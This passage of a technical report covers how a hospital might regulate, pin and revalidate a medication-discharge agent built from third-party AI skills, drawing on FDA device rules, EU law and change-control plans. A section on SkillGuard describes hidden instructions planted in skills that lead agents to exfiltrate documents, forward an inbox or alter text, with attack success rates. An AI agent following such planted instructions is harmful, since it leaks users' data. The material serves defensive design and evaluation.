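FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) sets the accuracy rules for monitors. The maker runs a clinical study that compares the monitor's readings with laboratory blood tests. For readings between 70 and 180 mg/dL in adults, the maker calculates the share that fall within 15% of the laboratory value. The lower one-sided 95% confidence bound on that share must be above 70%.

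If the laboratory value is 120, for example, any reading from 102 to 138 counts as close enough. Suppose a study has 1,000 readings in this range and 730 of them are close enough. The share is 73%, the lower bound is about 70.7%, and the monitor passes. With 720, the lower bound is about 69.7%, and the monitor fails. This calculation treats the readings as independent, but readings from the same person are not, so a real study would need a more careful calculation.

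The FDA pairs this 70% limit with much stricter limits on large errors. In the same range, the lower bound on the share of readings within 40% of the laboratory value must be above 99%. When the monitor reads below 70, no matching laboratory value may be above 180, because such a reading could lead a patient to eat sugar when they needed insulin. The hospital could do the same for its kidney-function skill, setting a loose limit on small errors and a very strict one on errors that would change a dose.

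FDA's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) requires a pump maker to have a tested specification of how other devices communicate with its pump. The maker also needs a procedure for sharing that specification with the makers of connected devices and checking that they have implemented it correctly. The devices must confirm each other's identity and share information such as battery level, remaining insulin and faults. If the connection fails, the pump must keep treatment safe, for instance by returning to a preset rate.

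FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) requires the controller's maker to have a plan for dividing complaints, injury reports and investigations among the companies involved. Both the controller and the pump must record commands, confirmations, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections. Without these records, investigators might be unable to tell which device caused a dosing error, and the FDA lists that uncertainty as a separate risk to patients.

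Under the diabetes rules, a controller may take readings only from monitors in the FDA's class and command only pumps in the matching class, unless the FDA accepts an alternative. The controller's label must also name the compatible devices and describe the permitted configurations. Even a monitor in the right class may not qualify, since FDA records include a category of integrated monitors that are not for use with automated insulin dosing. The rules therefore still produce an approved list, but they make adding a product much easier.

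Companies are still using this route. In December 2025, the FDA cleared a version of the Omnipod 5 algorithm as a controller (FDA, 2025). Some controllers are purely software, which makes them more like skills. SmartGuard, for example, runs inside a compatible pump, according to the device summary published by Innolitics.

### Conditions that skills do not yet meet

Third-party skills fall short of most of these conditions:

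| Condition for diabetes devices | Third-party skills today |
|---|---|
| Meet a common accuracy standard | Kidney-function and dosing skills have no agreed standard to meet. |
| Publish a tested interface | The skill format has no required fields for inputs, outputs or units. |
| Specify the device that hosts the software | The author may never have tried the skill on the hospital's host model or harness. |
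| Stay safe when data is missing or out of range | A script can stop reliably, but written instructions depend on the model to follow them. |
| Record commands and faults | The harness can do this for every skill. |
| Settle who handles faults | A vendor may sign a contract, but the author of a free skill probably will not. |

The hospital can deal with some of these gaps itself by writing the interface, keeping the records, and refusing any class C skill whose author will not agree to investigate faults. An accuracy standard is harder because one hospital can set a limit for its own use but cannot make all skill authors test against it.

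The diabetes rules also benefit from an unusually simple connection. The monitor passes on a glucose level, which means the same thing to every device and which a laboratory can check. Skills pass on many different quantities, along with advice such as "be cautious in frail patients," which no laboratory can test. So this approach should work well for skills that calculate a number, but it helps much less with the discharge-letter skill.

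### Assessing parts before anyone builds the system

The diabetes rules cover one kind of treatment, but some engineers have tried to do the same for medical devices in general through medical application platforms. *Challenges and Directions for Lifecycle Processes Supporting Conformity Assessment* (2019) describes these as safety-critical computing platforms that connect devices, hospital IT systems and displays, and run apps that can read from the devices and control them. The harness plays a similar role for skills.

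A maker could test the shared platform once and reuse the evidence in every system built on it. Engineers would then concentrate on what differs between systems, such as which devices and apps are present, because unexpected interference also tends to come from these differences. The paper suggests several protections, including a design that keeps one device's messages from disrupting another's and a list of the individual devices or sets of devices that may work together.

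It is unclear how much testing this would save. The paper says that regulators had no clear way to decide how much credit to give a platform they had already approved, and that a company could wrongly reuse old evidence for a system it didn't apply to. A hospital that reuses its harness for a second agent, such as one that books clinic appointments, would have the same problem. It might be able to reuse its tests of file permissions, but it would have to test again how often the model opens the right skill.

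AAMI's *Standard for Safety for Medical Device Interoperability* (2019), also known as AAMI/UL 2800-1, turns some of these ideas into requirements. AAMI is an American association for medical technology, and it wrote the standard with the safety organisation UL. Each company has to:

- assess and manage the weaknesses of its own product
- understand and follow the published specifications of the products it connects to
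- tell the other companies what they need to know to keep the whole system safe

The companies share responsibility for the finished system and have to make clear who meets which requirement. UL Standards & Engagement says the publishers reorganised the document into four standards in June 2022 without changing its technical content.

The standard is voluntary, and following it does not count as regulatory approval. It is probably most useful to the hospital as a basis for contracts. The dosing vendor could agree to disclose its skill's assumptions, known faults and planned changes, and the hospital could agree to report errors to the vendor.

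### European rules for whoever combines devices

In Europe, the law makes whoever combines medical products responsible for checking that they are compatible. Article 22 of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), usually called the Medical Devices Regulation, covers "systems" and "procedure packs." A procedure pack is a set of products packaged together for a medical purpose. The Norwegian Medical Products Agency's *Systems and procedure packs of medical devices* defines a system as a combination of products intended to be connected or combined for a medical purpose, whether or not they are packaged together.

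The simpler route is for devices that already carry a CE mark, which shows that they meet EU rules. The assembler has to use them within their makers' limits and sign a statement that it:

1. checked that the products are compatible, following the makers' instructions
2. packaged them and passed on the makers' information to users
3. monitored, verified and validated its own work in combining them

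The combination then needs no additional CE mark. But if the assembler includes a device without a CE mark, or if the combination does not suit the devices' original purposes, the law treats the whole combination as a new device that must go through the usual assessment, and the assembler takes on a manufacturer's obligations.

A company that sold the discharge agent in Europe would find it hard to use the simpler route. The dosing skill is probably a device, so it would already need a CE mark. The company also could not check compatibility against the makers' instructions if a skill's author had not stated which patients the skill was for. The second route, in which the assembler is responsible for the whole combination, is a more realistic model for most sets of third-party skills.

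Article 22 applies to combinations that someone places on the market, so a hospital that builds an agent only for its own wards should ask a lawyer which rules apply. The EU is also revising the regulation, so the rules may change. The UK Government expects the EU to adopt the revision in the second quarter of 2027.

### The Clinical Harness proposal

None of these rules covers what an agent does from one moment to the next. The Clinical Harness, which Xu and colleagues proposed in June 2026, is a detailed design for doing this with a fixed pathway. It has five main parts:

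1. Every skill has a card. Besides its version and intended use, the card lists the skill's inputs and outputs, the patients to exclude, the supporting evidence, what happens when the skill fails, and who must review the result.
2. A registry stores the cards and acts as a permission system. The harness refuses to run an unregistered skill, or to run a registered one outside its stated limits. For example, it would block a skill that reads CT scans if the scanner's settings were outside the range its developers had tested.
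3. A fixed clinical graph, in effect a flowchart, shows which skill may follow which, under what conditions, and where a clinician has to review the work.
4. Skills pass their results to each other in structured records that include the measurement, its source, its unit, the skill's confidence and the validation status. The model may explain a result in ordinary language, but its explanation cannot be the only thing that controls the next step.
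5. The harness stops if it receives an unregistered input or if the graph has no path to the requested step. When two skills disagree, it sends the conflict for review instead of averaging their answers.

Xu and colleagues illustrate this with nine skills for osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. A routine CT scan triggers a screening skill. A low-risk patient may receive only advice about bone health. For a high-risk patient, the harness also runs skills for diagnosis and fracture risk, and a treatment skill combines the results into a proposal. A clinician then accepts, changes or rejects the proposal. Later, a new fracture or a fall in bone density can trigger the fracture-risk skill again.

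The model can still propose the next step, but the harness decides whether to allow it. Xu and colleagues argue that letting a model choose skills freely makes its path unstable and leaves it unclear who is accountable, especially when effects build up over several steps. Experiments in which agents left relevant skills unopened give some support to the claim about instability. But a fixed graph could fail patients its designers did not think of. Xu and colleagues did not compare the two approaches.

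The nine-skill system is only a specification, without clinical results, data or software. The first evidence would have to come from the staged rollout that Xu and colleagues recommend. They also warn that a technically correct safeguard can fail in practice if it gives staff too many alerts.

The osteoporosis treatment skill takes kidney function as an input and may suggest a class of medicine, but its card does not allow it to adjust doses on its own. So even this tightly controlled design leaves out the task the hospital most needs to control in its discharge agent.

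### What permissions can and cannot stop

A less restrictive option is to let the model choose its skills but control what it can do with them. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for this, modelled on Android's app permissions. Each skill comes with a manifest, a file that lists the permissions it needs, such as reading files or sending data to a website. Before the agent uses a tool, a hook in the harness compares the action with the permissions in force and can allow it, ask the user or block it. If the agent wants to run a command, a second small agent first works out which permissions the command and any scripts it calls would need.

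For example, an attacker might add a line to a document-editing skill telling the agent to run a "backup" script that secretly sends the document to the attacker. The original skill has no permission to send data to a website, so SkillGuard blocks the script.

Pan and colleagues tested 50 skills in three agents. They gave each agent altered skills that contained either an obvious attack or one disguised as part of the normal instructions:

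| Measure | Without SkillGuard | With SkillGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised attacks that succeeded | 53 of 150 (35.3%) | 31 of 150 (20.7%) |
| Obvious attacks that succeeded | 55 of 150 (36.7%) | 27 of 150 (18.0%) |
| Legitimate tasks completed | 108 of 124 (87.1%) | 100 of 124 (80.6%) |

The agents also used 24.7% more tokens on average. Running times fell for Claude Code, which tended to stop when SkillGuard blocked it, but almost doubled for Codex, which tended to try another approach.

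Permissions help, but more than half of the disguised attacks that succeeded without them still succeeded with them. Gemini CLI was the most vulnerable of the three agents, with disguised attacks succeeding in 54% of runs even with SkillGuard on. All of the drop in completed tasks came from Codex, which fell from 40 of 41 to 32. Pan and colleagues suggest that some manifests may have left out permissions the agent needed for legitimate work.

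These results could understate or overstate the protection. The researchers automatically approved every permission a skill declared, so a careful user who refused suspicious requests might be better protected. But the researchers also wrote the manifests themselves after studying the safe version of each skill. An attacker who writes both the skill and its manifest could ask for more permissions. The agents also ran on fairly small models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and stronger models may behave differently.

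SkillGuard checks each action against one list of permissions for the whole session, and loading a skill adds its permissions to that list. It therefore probably would not stop two skills from leaking a patient's record together. To prevent this, the hospital would need an extra rule that forbids the agent from sending anything after it has opened a record.

Permissions matter less for clinical errors because an agent can do harm with a permission it legitimately has. In one attack that got through, a skill with permission to send email forwarded the user's entire inbox. In another, a skill with permission to edit a document replaced politically sensitive words. Many skills may not need special permissions at all, but they can still give bad medical advice. Of 1,260 public skills that Pan and colleagues examined, 476 contained no explicit instruction to use a file, website or similar resource.

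### Which option catches the wrong kidney value?

The hospital can judge these options by applying them to the 82-year-old woman whose kidney-function skill used a different formula from the one her dosing skill needed, which doubled her dose of dabigatran:

| Control | Does it stop the wrong dose? |
|---|---|
| Free composition | No. The model may pass the value on without noticing the difference. |
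| Permissions | No. Both skills do only what they have permission to do. |
| Approved list | Only if staff find the mismatch before they approve the pair. |
| Fixed order of steps | No. The agent already runs the two skills in the right order. |
| Structured output that names the formula | Yes. The harness sees that the formula is wrong and stops. |

A structured record must contain the right fields to prevent this error. A unit check would catch the original figure of 50, because its unit includes a standard body size. But if the kidney-function skill adjusts the figure to the patient's own size, the harness sees this:

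| Field | What the kidney-function skill sends | What the dosing skill needs | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 40 | A number | Yes |
| Unit | mL/min | mL/min | Yes |
| Test date | Yesterday | Within the last seven days | Yes |
| Formula | CKD-EPI 2021 | Cockcroft-Gault | **No** |

Only the last row shows the problem. The Clinical Harness records the source and unit of a measurement, but the hospital would have to make sure the recorded source includes the formula. The hospital would also have to check that the label is correct, since a faulty script could label a CKD-EPI result "Cockcroft-Gault." The formula is simple enough that the harness can easily repeat the calculation to check.

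The best arrangement for the discharge agent is probably a fixed pathway for the doses, with more freedom for the model elsewhere:

1. The model proposes a list of medicines from the patient's record, and the doctor confirms it.
2. The approved-medicines skill replaces any medicine the hospital does not stock.
3. The allergy and drug-interaction skills check the resulting list.
4. The kidney-function script sends its result to the dosing script in fixed fields, together with any interaction that affects a dose.
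5. The harness copies the doses into the draft, and the model writes the letter around them.

If anyone changes the list after step 2, the harness returns to that step. A late replacement then gets the same checks as every other medicine, which deals with the problem of skills running in the wrong order. The model can still make mistakes in steps 1 and 5, so the hospital has to keep testing those steps with all twelve skills installed, or with a smaller approved set for each step.

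The pathway will stop for some patients. Suppose the hospital discharges 40 people a day and four of them do not fit it. Pharmacists would work out those four patients' doses by hand, as they did for everyone before the hospital used the agent. That extra work is reasonable if it avoids a doubled dose of blood thinner. If 20 patients a day did not fit, staff would be tempted to loosen the checks, and the hospital would do better to add a tested branch for the most common type of patient among them.

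## Agreeing changes in advance with a change-control plan

A fixed pathway protects patients only while its parts are up to date. Drug makers revise their dosing advice, laboratories replace their computer systems, and skill authors correct mistakes. If the dosing function is a medical device, some of these changes may need the FDA's permission before they reach patients. A change-control plan lets a manufacturer get that permission in advance for changes it can describe and test.

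Suppose the FDA has cleared the discharge agent's dosing function and the hospital is the legal manufacturer.

### When a change needs a new submission

Most class II devices reach the US market through a substantial-equivalence review called a 510(k). After clearance, the manufacturer must decide whether each change needs another one. Under the regulations cited in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a change needs a new 510(k) if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change in the intended use. The rule for the highest-risk devices is broader because it omits the word "significantly". For other changes, the manufacturer keeps a record and goes ahead.

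In 2017 the FDA published a set of questions to help manufacturers apply this rule to software. The main ones are:

| Question | Usual result if the answer is yes | Example for the discharge agent |
|---|---|---|
| Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity? | Record it | A security fix for a library that the dosing script uses |
| Does it only return the software to the specification the FDA cleared? | Record it | Correcting a typing error in the dosing table |
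| Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that existing safeguards do not control? | New 510(k) | Letting the agent set doses for liquid medicines |
| Could it significantly affect how well the software does its clinical job? | New 510(k) | A new rule that halves the dose of a blood thinner for some patients |

The manufacturer has to compare each new version with the last one the FDA cleared, so that a series of small changes does not add up to a large one without review.

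These questions are hard to answer for a skill's written text because the hospital cannot know whether a new sentence affects the agent's clinical work until it has run the agent many times.

The default rule is also slow. The FDA's target for reviewing a 510(k) is 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer. If a drug's labeling changes to a lower dose, the agent could keep proposing the old, higher dose for three months or more while the FDA reviews the update.

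### What section 515C allows

In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the main US law on medical devices. A manufacturer no longer needs a new submission for a change that is consistent with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) the FDA has authorized. PCCPs are optional, and the law does not limit them to AI. This matters for the discharge agent because its dosing script is ordinary arithmetic, while a language model writes the rest of the draft. The FDA's detailed guidance covers functions that use an AI model. According to the law firm King & Spalding, a separate draft guidance from August 2024 applies the same idea to devices without AI.

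The current version of FDA's AI guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends the same three-part plan as the December 2024 version. The consultancy The FDA Group reports that the agency removed references to Biden-era AI policy. The 2024 text had cited the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* and taken its definition of AI from a 2023 executive order.

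The hospital must submit the plan to the FDA as part of an application for the device, and the FDA has to be satisfied with the device and every change in the plan. If they cannot agree on the plan, the FDA may authorize the device without it. Revising the plan later generally requires another submission. *Small Change*, a commentary by the regulatory consultant Baumhardt (2025), points out that a Special 510(k), a shorter application for changes to a company's own device, can revise an existing plan but cannot establish a new one.

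A manufacturer that departs from its plan may be breaking the law, and the FDA can seek to seize the product or ask a court to stop its sale.

### The three parts of a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists the planned changes and how the device should perform after each one. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. They must stay within the device's intended use. Changes that may be suitable include:

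- better measured performance, usually after retraining on new data
- new sources of the same kind of input, or new compatible equipment
- better support for a group of patients whom the intended use already includes

The manufacturer should also state how often it expects to make each change, whether the change will reach every site, and whether a person or software will install it. The FDA will consider automatic changes, and an agent that rewrote its own skills would need them. But *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes self-improving medical agents as an aspiration rather than a solved problem. A hospital that pins its skills should plan for manual changes only.

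The second part is the modification protocol, which sets out how the manufacturer will make, test and release each change. It has four components, which the hospital could adapt to skills:

| Component | For a typical AI device | For a skill update |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | Collect representative cases and keep the test cases separate from the training data | Hide the test patients from whoever edits the skill, and add new patients regularly |
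| Retraining | State which parts will change, why, and what will trigger retraining | Name the files that may change and the acceptable reasons, such as revised drug labeling |
| Performance evaluation | Set pass marks in advance and test the whole device | Do the same with all twelve skills installed |
| Update procedures | Tell users, revise the instructions, monitor results and consider how to restore the old version | Do the same and record the new hash |

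Hiding the test patients matters more as updates accumulate. If the hospital tests 48 updates a year on the same 200 patients, authors who see the results could gradually tailor their skills to those patients without making the skills work better for anyone else.

The FDA expects the manufacturer to compare a modified AI model with both the original version and the most recent one. If a plan only required each version to be no more than one percentage point worse than the last, then after ten updates the agent could be ten points worse than the one the FDA cleared, even though every update had passed.

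If a change fails its tests, a manufacturer that cannot resolve the failure must record the result and not release the change. The manufacturer may repeat a test if an investigation shows that the failure was unrelated to the plan. The hospital should define this exception narrowly, allowing another attempt after the test computer crashes, for example, but not after a disappointing score. An agent's results vary from run to run, so a bad update with a 5% chance of passing a test by luck has about a 14% chance of passing at least once in three attempts (1 − 0.95³).

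The third part, the impact assessment, covers the benefits and risks of each change and how the tests control those risks. It also has to cover how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. This part best fits an agent with many skills.

Suppose the plan allows two changes. The first lets the kidney-function script report any creatinine clearance above 90 mL/min as 90, much as some laboratories report high kidney values only as "above 90." The second lets the hospital add rules from approved drug labeling to the dosing table. For example, the US labeling for edoxaban, a blood thinner, says not to use it to prevent strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat if their clearance is above 95 mL/min, because it works less well for them.

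The first change is harmless if no dosing rule depends on values above 90, and the second is harmless if the script reports exact values. If both changes are made, the dosing script never receives a value above 95, so the agent could propose edoxaban for patients who should not take it. Testing each change separately would not reveal the problem.

### An example from the FDA

The FDA's guidance includes hypothetical examples to show the limits of a plan. In one, software examines chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's list. The plan allows the manufacturer to add compatible X-ray machines and to retrain the software to detect more misplaced tubes. Because the manufacturer meets its detection target and shows that results on the new machines are statistically equivalent to those on the old ones, it can release both changes without a new submission.

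The manufacturer then uses the same images to teach the software to detect a collapsed lung. The new function is as accurate as the original, but it needs a new submission because the plan did not include it. A hospital could easily make the mistake of assuming that the plan covers a new skill because the skill tested well.

Even a change listed in the plan can fall outside it if the manufacturer does not follow the protocol. In another of the FDA's examples, a company retrains its ventilator software as planned but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so it needs a new submission. Similarly, if the hospital's plan says that two pharmacists will agree on the correct doses before each test, the hospital cannot rely on one when the other is on holiday.

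### Which skill changes would fit?

The FDA's guidance does not mention agent skills, but its requirements suggest how it might treat four possible changes:

| Change | Is it specific? | Can the hospital plan a good test? | Does it fit a plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An updated dosing table | Yes, if the plan names the medicines and the source of the rules | Yes. A program can check every rule. | Yes |
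| A reworded description | Only if the plan limits the purpose of the new wording | Yes, but it takes many runs of the complete agent | Perhaps, with conditions |
| A new skill from a known author | No | No. The skill may not exist yet. | No |
| Any future skill from a public registry | No | No | No |

The dosing table is the easiest case because the hospital can say exactly what a correct update looks like. It should still exclude medicines that need a different kind of calculation.

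For a reworded description, the hospital's plan could allow new wording for the discharge-letter skill only to make the agent open it more reliably, with a target such as 99% of discharges. The plan would also set limits on any fall in the use of other skills and on errors in the drafts. A plan that said "staff may improve the descriptions" would be far too vague. The FDA accepts similar improvements in measured performance for other AI devices. Because the pathway is fixed, new wording cannot change the dose calculation, but it could still affect the list of medicines the model proposes or how the model explains the doses in the letter.

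A known author gives the hospital reason to consider a new skill, but the FDA cannot tell from the author's reputation what the skill will do. The university group that wrote the kidney-function skill might next write one for liver function, which would resemble the collapsed-lung detector in the FDA's example. A registry is worse because its future skills have no common purpose or author, and some could take the agent outside its intended use.

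The dosing vendor might also have an FDA-authorized plan for its own product. That plan would let the vendor release certain updates without asking the FDA again, but it would not show that an update works with the hospital's other eleven skills. The hospital should therefore keep the old version pinned until it has finished its own tests.

### Could the FDA approve a class of skills?

A plan might describe a class of acceptable skills instead of naming each one. An example in the FDA's guidance gives some support for this. In the example, software that analyses photographs of skin lesions has a plan for adding smartphones and tablets. Each device's camera must meet a minimum specification, and the software must perform well enough with it, but the plan does not have to name each device.

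The hospital could write a similar specification for a kidney-function script. Any script would qualify if it used the Cockcroft-Gault formula, accepted and returned fixed fields, had no internet access, and matched the hospital's own calculation on all 905,032 combinations of sex, age, weight and creatinine described earlier. Who wrote the script would matter much less, because the harness would isolate it and the hospital would have checked its answers across the whole agreed range. If the university group stopped maintaining its skill, the hospital could switch to another within days. Slow approval is also a safety risk, because patients may have to rely on a faulty or outdated skill while they wait.

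The case against approving a class of skills is that the FDA has to be satisfied with each change in the plan, and nobody can examine a skill that does not exist yet. The FDA would have to rely on the specification, which must include everything that could matter. Engineers can probably write such a specification for a camera, but not yet for a page of instructions, which may affect other skills in ways its author did not expect. An author could also deliberately write a skill that passes the hospital's tests and behaves badly afterwards, whereas a phone maker has little reason to fool skin-lesion software.

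A class also makes the impact assessment much harder. If a plan allowed ten optional skills, the hospital could install them in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and it would have to explain how the skills affect one another.

Approving a class seems reasonable for isolated scripts that perform a fully specified calculation, but not for written skills that share the model's context. Even for such scripts, a manufacturer would have few precedents to follow. MedTech Dive reported in the months after August 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

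### What the FDA is considering for generative AI

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's summary, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency expects changes to these devices' models, prompts, sources of information and safeguards. Skills would fit easily on that list. The FDA is considering controls for such changes, ranging from a record in the manufacturer's own files to FDA authorization before each change. PCCPs are one option for changes that a manufacturer can anticipate.

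The FDA also asks how manufacturers should detect changes that another company makes to the underlying model. A PCCP is poorly suited to this problem because the manufacturer cannot test a change before release without knowing about it. The hospital needs a contract that gives it a fixed version of the host model and advance notice of any replacement.

A model developer could also voluntarily give the FDA a "master file" of confidential information that device makers could refer to in their own applications. This could make it easier to change the host model. A similar file for widely used skills would also be useful, but the author of a free skill may have little reason to prepare one.

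The most important question for skills may be whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. If it did, manufacturers might be able to propose broader change-control plans. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, the regulatory consultant Lenz (2026) points out that the FDA has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it. Lenz also notes that US quality rules require new checks when a manufacturer changes a design, but a generative AI device's performance may drift without any distinct change.

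The discussion paper does not change any rules, and some of its ideas may need new legislation. The FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a professional society for regulatory specialists. Covington (2026) warns that formal policy could take months or years. After the FDA's first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, the main guidance took several years, and the first PCCPs appeared meanwhile through decisions on individual products. A company with a narrow, well-tested plan for skills might set a precedent in the same way. It should discuss the plan with the FDA before applying, as the agency encourages all manufacturers to do.

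### Europe, Britain and vehicle software

A company that sells the agent in Europe must consider two laws. Under the Medical Devices Regulation, makers of the highest-risk devices need a notified body to approve any change that could affect the device's safety, performance or conditions of use. A notified body is an independent organisation that assesses devices under EU law. Makers of many other devices must tell their notified body about substantial changes to their quality system or product range.

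The Regulation's better-known "significant change" test is narrower. Some older devices can stay on the market temporarily under certificates from the previous rules, but they lose this right if their design or intended purpose changes significantly. A new discharge agent would have no such certificate, so the test would not apply.

The EU's AI Act adds requirements for AI in medical devices that need a notified body's assessment. These systems need a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, the Act exempts changes that the provider set out in advance. This exemption is the closest EU equivalent to a PCCP.

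Updating a skill does not retrain the model, so it is unclear whether that exemption would apply. The company could still argue that it had planned the update from the start, so it is not a substantial modification. Even if this argument succeeded, the update might still need approval under the Medical Devices Regulation.

The AI Act originally set August 2, 2027, as the start date for these rules on medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying it to August 2, 2028, at the latest. Both laws may change, so a company should check their current text and dates before writing a plan.

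Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, has supported change-control plans in principle. In October 2023 it published five guiding principles for them with the FDA and Health Canada. Under these principles, a plan should be narrow, reflect the level of risk, rest on evidence, be transparent to users, and cover the device's whole life. The principles are not law and do not give a manufacturer the legal permission that section 515C provides. At an industry conference in October 2026, British and American officials were still discussing how to regulate generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

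Car makers follow a different system under UN Regulation 156, which took effect in 2021. An authority inspects the manufacturer's process for managing software updates and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. Before each update, the manufacturer has to:

1. identify other systems in the vehicle that depend on the software
2. confirm that the update is compatible with each vehicle's existing hardware and software
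3. decide whether it affects anything the authorities have approved

If the update does affect an approved function, the manufacturer has to go back to the authority. For over-the-air updates, it also has to make sure that a failed update leaves the vehicle with its previous software or in a safe state.

Regulation 156 does not approve future changes in advance, so it could not replace a PCCP, but its checks would still work well for skills. The second check would catch a ward computer that was still running an older version of the kidney-function script when the new dosing table arrived.

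### A one-page plan for the discharge agent

A plan for the FDA would be much longer and would include full test methods. A one-page version for the invented discharge agent could start by sorting six possible changes:

| Change | Decision | Test or reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A new dosing rule, copied from approved labeling, for a medicine named in the plan | Covered | The dosing script matches the pharmacists' calculations for every combination tested. |
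| 2. Creatinine results from a second laboratory system, in µmol/L instead of mg/dL | Covered | The harness converts the unit correctly, and the doses stay the same. |
| 3. A new description for the discharge-letter skill | Covered with conditions | The agent opens the letter skill in at least 99% of discharges. The use of other skills and the number of errors stay within agreed limits. |
| 4. A kidney-function script from a different author | Covered with conditions | The script meets the full specification, passes a security review, and adds no text to the model's context. |
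| 5. A liver-function skill from the university group | Outside | It adds a function that the FDA has not reviewed. |
| 6. A new host model | Outside | It could affect the medicines list, the letter and how the agent uses every skill. |

For each covered change, the hospital would follow the same procedure:

1. The person proposing the change writes down its purpose and the files it will affect. Staff make only one change at a time.
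2. A second person tests the complete agent on patients whom the editor has not seen, and compares the results with both the current version and the one the FDA cleared.
3. If the change fails, the hospital records the result and keeps the current version. Staff may repeat a test only if they find a fault in the test itself.
4. The chief pharmacist and clinical safety officer approve the new hash. They tell doctors and pharmacists about any difference that affects their work.
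5. The hospital keeps the previous version ready in case the new one causes problems.

The impact assessment would focus on the kidney-function and dosing scripts, because changes 1, 2 and 4 can all affect the same dose. After any of these changes, staff would test the whole calculation from the laboratory result to the proposed dose. The tests would include patients with very high as well as very low kidney function, which would catch the edoxaban problem. Every six months, staff would also test the combined effect of all the changes since clearance.

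The FDA is most likely to question change 4, because the plan would cover a script the agency has not seen. If the FDA objected, the hospital could remove that change and keep the other three.

A change outside the plan does not always need a new submission. The hospital would use the FDA's ordinary questions about software changes to decide. The liver-function skill would probably need a submission if it affected doses, and a new host model probably would too. Vendors of commercial models retire old versions, so the hospital should ask how long its version will remain available and start preparing the replacement well before it is retired.

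## Deciding when a change requires revalidation, and how much

Even when regulators allow a change to the discharge agent, the hospital still has to decide how much testing the change needs. Correcting a typing error may not require asking the FDA, but it could still alter what the agent writes for a patient. After every change, staff have to revalidate the agent, which means renewing the evidence that the new configuration is safe for its intended use. Renewing all the evidence each time would be too expensive, so they first need to work out which results the change puts in doubt.

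### What each kind of change puts in doubt

| What changes | Evidence in doubt | Evidence that probably still holds |
|---|---|---|
| A skill's body | How well the agent does that skill's job, alone and alongside the other eleven | Tests of isolated scripts |
| A skill's description | How often the agent opens that skill and every other skill | Tests of isolated scripts |
| A script | Its calculations, its security review, and the contracts of skills that use its output | How often the agent opens each skill |
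| A dependency, such as a software library | The script's results and its security review | Tests of written instructions |
| Content that a skill fetches from the internet | Every result that relied on the content, possibly from an unknown date | Very little |
| Permissions | The check on what all twelve skills can do together | Tests of calculations |
| The host model | Almost every test that ran the agent, and any trial of how well staff catch its errors | Tests of isolated scripts |
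| The harness | How often the agent opens each skill, and whether blocks and unit checks work | Scripts tested outside the harness |
| A clinical guideline | The "correct" answers that staff used to score the tests | How often the agent opens each skill |
| The patient population | Whether the test patients still resemble the patients on the wards | Tests that covered every combination of inputs |

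The last two triggers are easy to miss because no file changes. A new guideline can make a previously correct dose wrong, and a new ward for frail older people can violate an assumption in the dosing skill's contract. The hospital should make one named pharmacist responsible for watching for both.

Replacing the host model affects more of the validation evidence than any other change. Feng, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed separate sets of skills for three models and then swapped them in *EvoMoSkill*. On simulated household tasks, the small model Qwen3.5-4B succeeded 88.1% of the time with skills developed for it, but only 64.9% with skills developed for Claude Opus 4.6. Skills developed for another model were always better than none, but on all three benchmarks each model did best with its own. A skill that works well on a hospital's current model could therefore do noticeably worse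 on its replacement, even a more capable one.

### Why everything needs a pinned version

The hospital pins each skill to one recorded version, identified by the hash of its folder. The harness recalculates the hash at startup and won't run if it differs from the recorded one. The hospital also needs to pin the libraries the scripts use, the harness and its settings, and a dated copy of the drug database. It can't calculate a hash for a host model that runs on another company's computers, so it has to rely on a dated version name and its contract with the company.

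Revalidation starts when somebody learns of a change, and if a skill updates itself overnight, nobody knows there is anything to test. An unpinned skill can also spoil a test already under way. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Agent Skill Evolution* that successive versions of revised public skills were typically less than three days apart, so a skill could easily change during a week of testing.

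An unpinned model causes the same problem. Suppose the model changes halfway through 600 runs, and the agent makes no errors in the first 300 runs and six in the rest. The overall error rate is 1%, but the model now in use makes errors in about 2% of runs. Staff would also have no old version to compare with the new one.

A pinned skill also stops receiving security fixes, so the hospital still has to look for updates regularly and decide on each one.

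### What IEC 62304 requires after a change

The formal duties come from IEC's *Medical device software* (2006), the text of IEC 62304, which covers the risks of software changes, change control and the verification of fixes. When released software needs to change, the manufacturer has to:

1. analyse how the change would affect the product and the systems it connects to, and approve it before anyone makes it
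2. check whether it could cause harm in a new way or interfere with an existing safeguard
3. identify any earlier work that it has to repeat, including the choice of safety class
4. verify the change, repeat any test whose result is no longer valid, and look for unintended side effects
5. keep records that connect the original problem, the approval and the version tested

The second duty matters for the discharge agent because several of its safeguards depend on details of the skills. For example, the harness blocks any draft for which the dosing script has not run. If an update renames the script, the harness might block every draft, and staff might then switch the safeguard off to get patients home.

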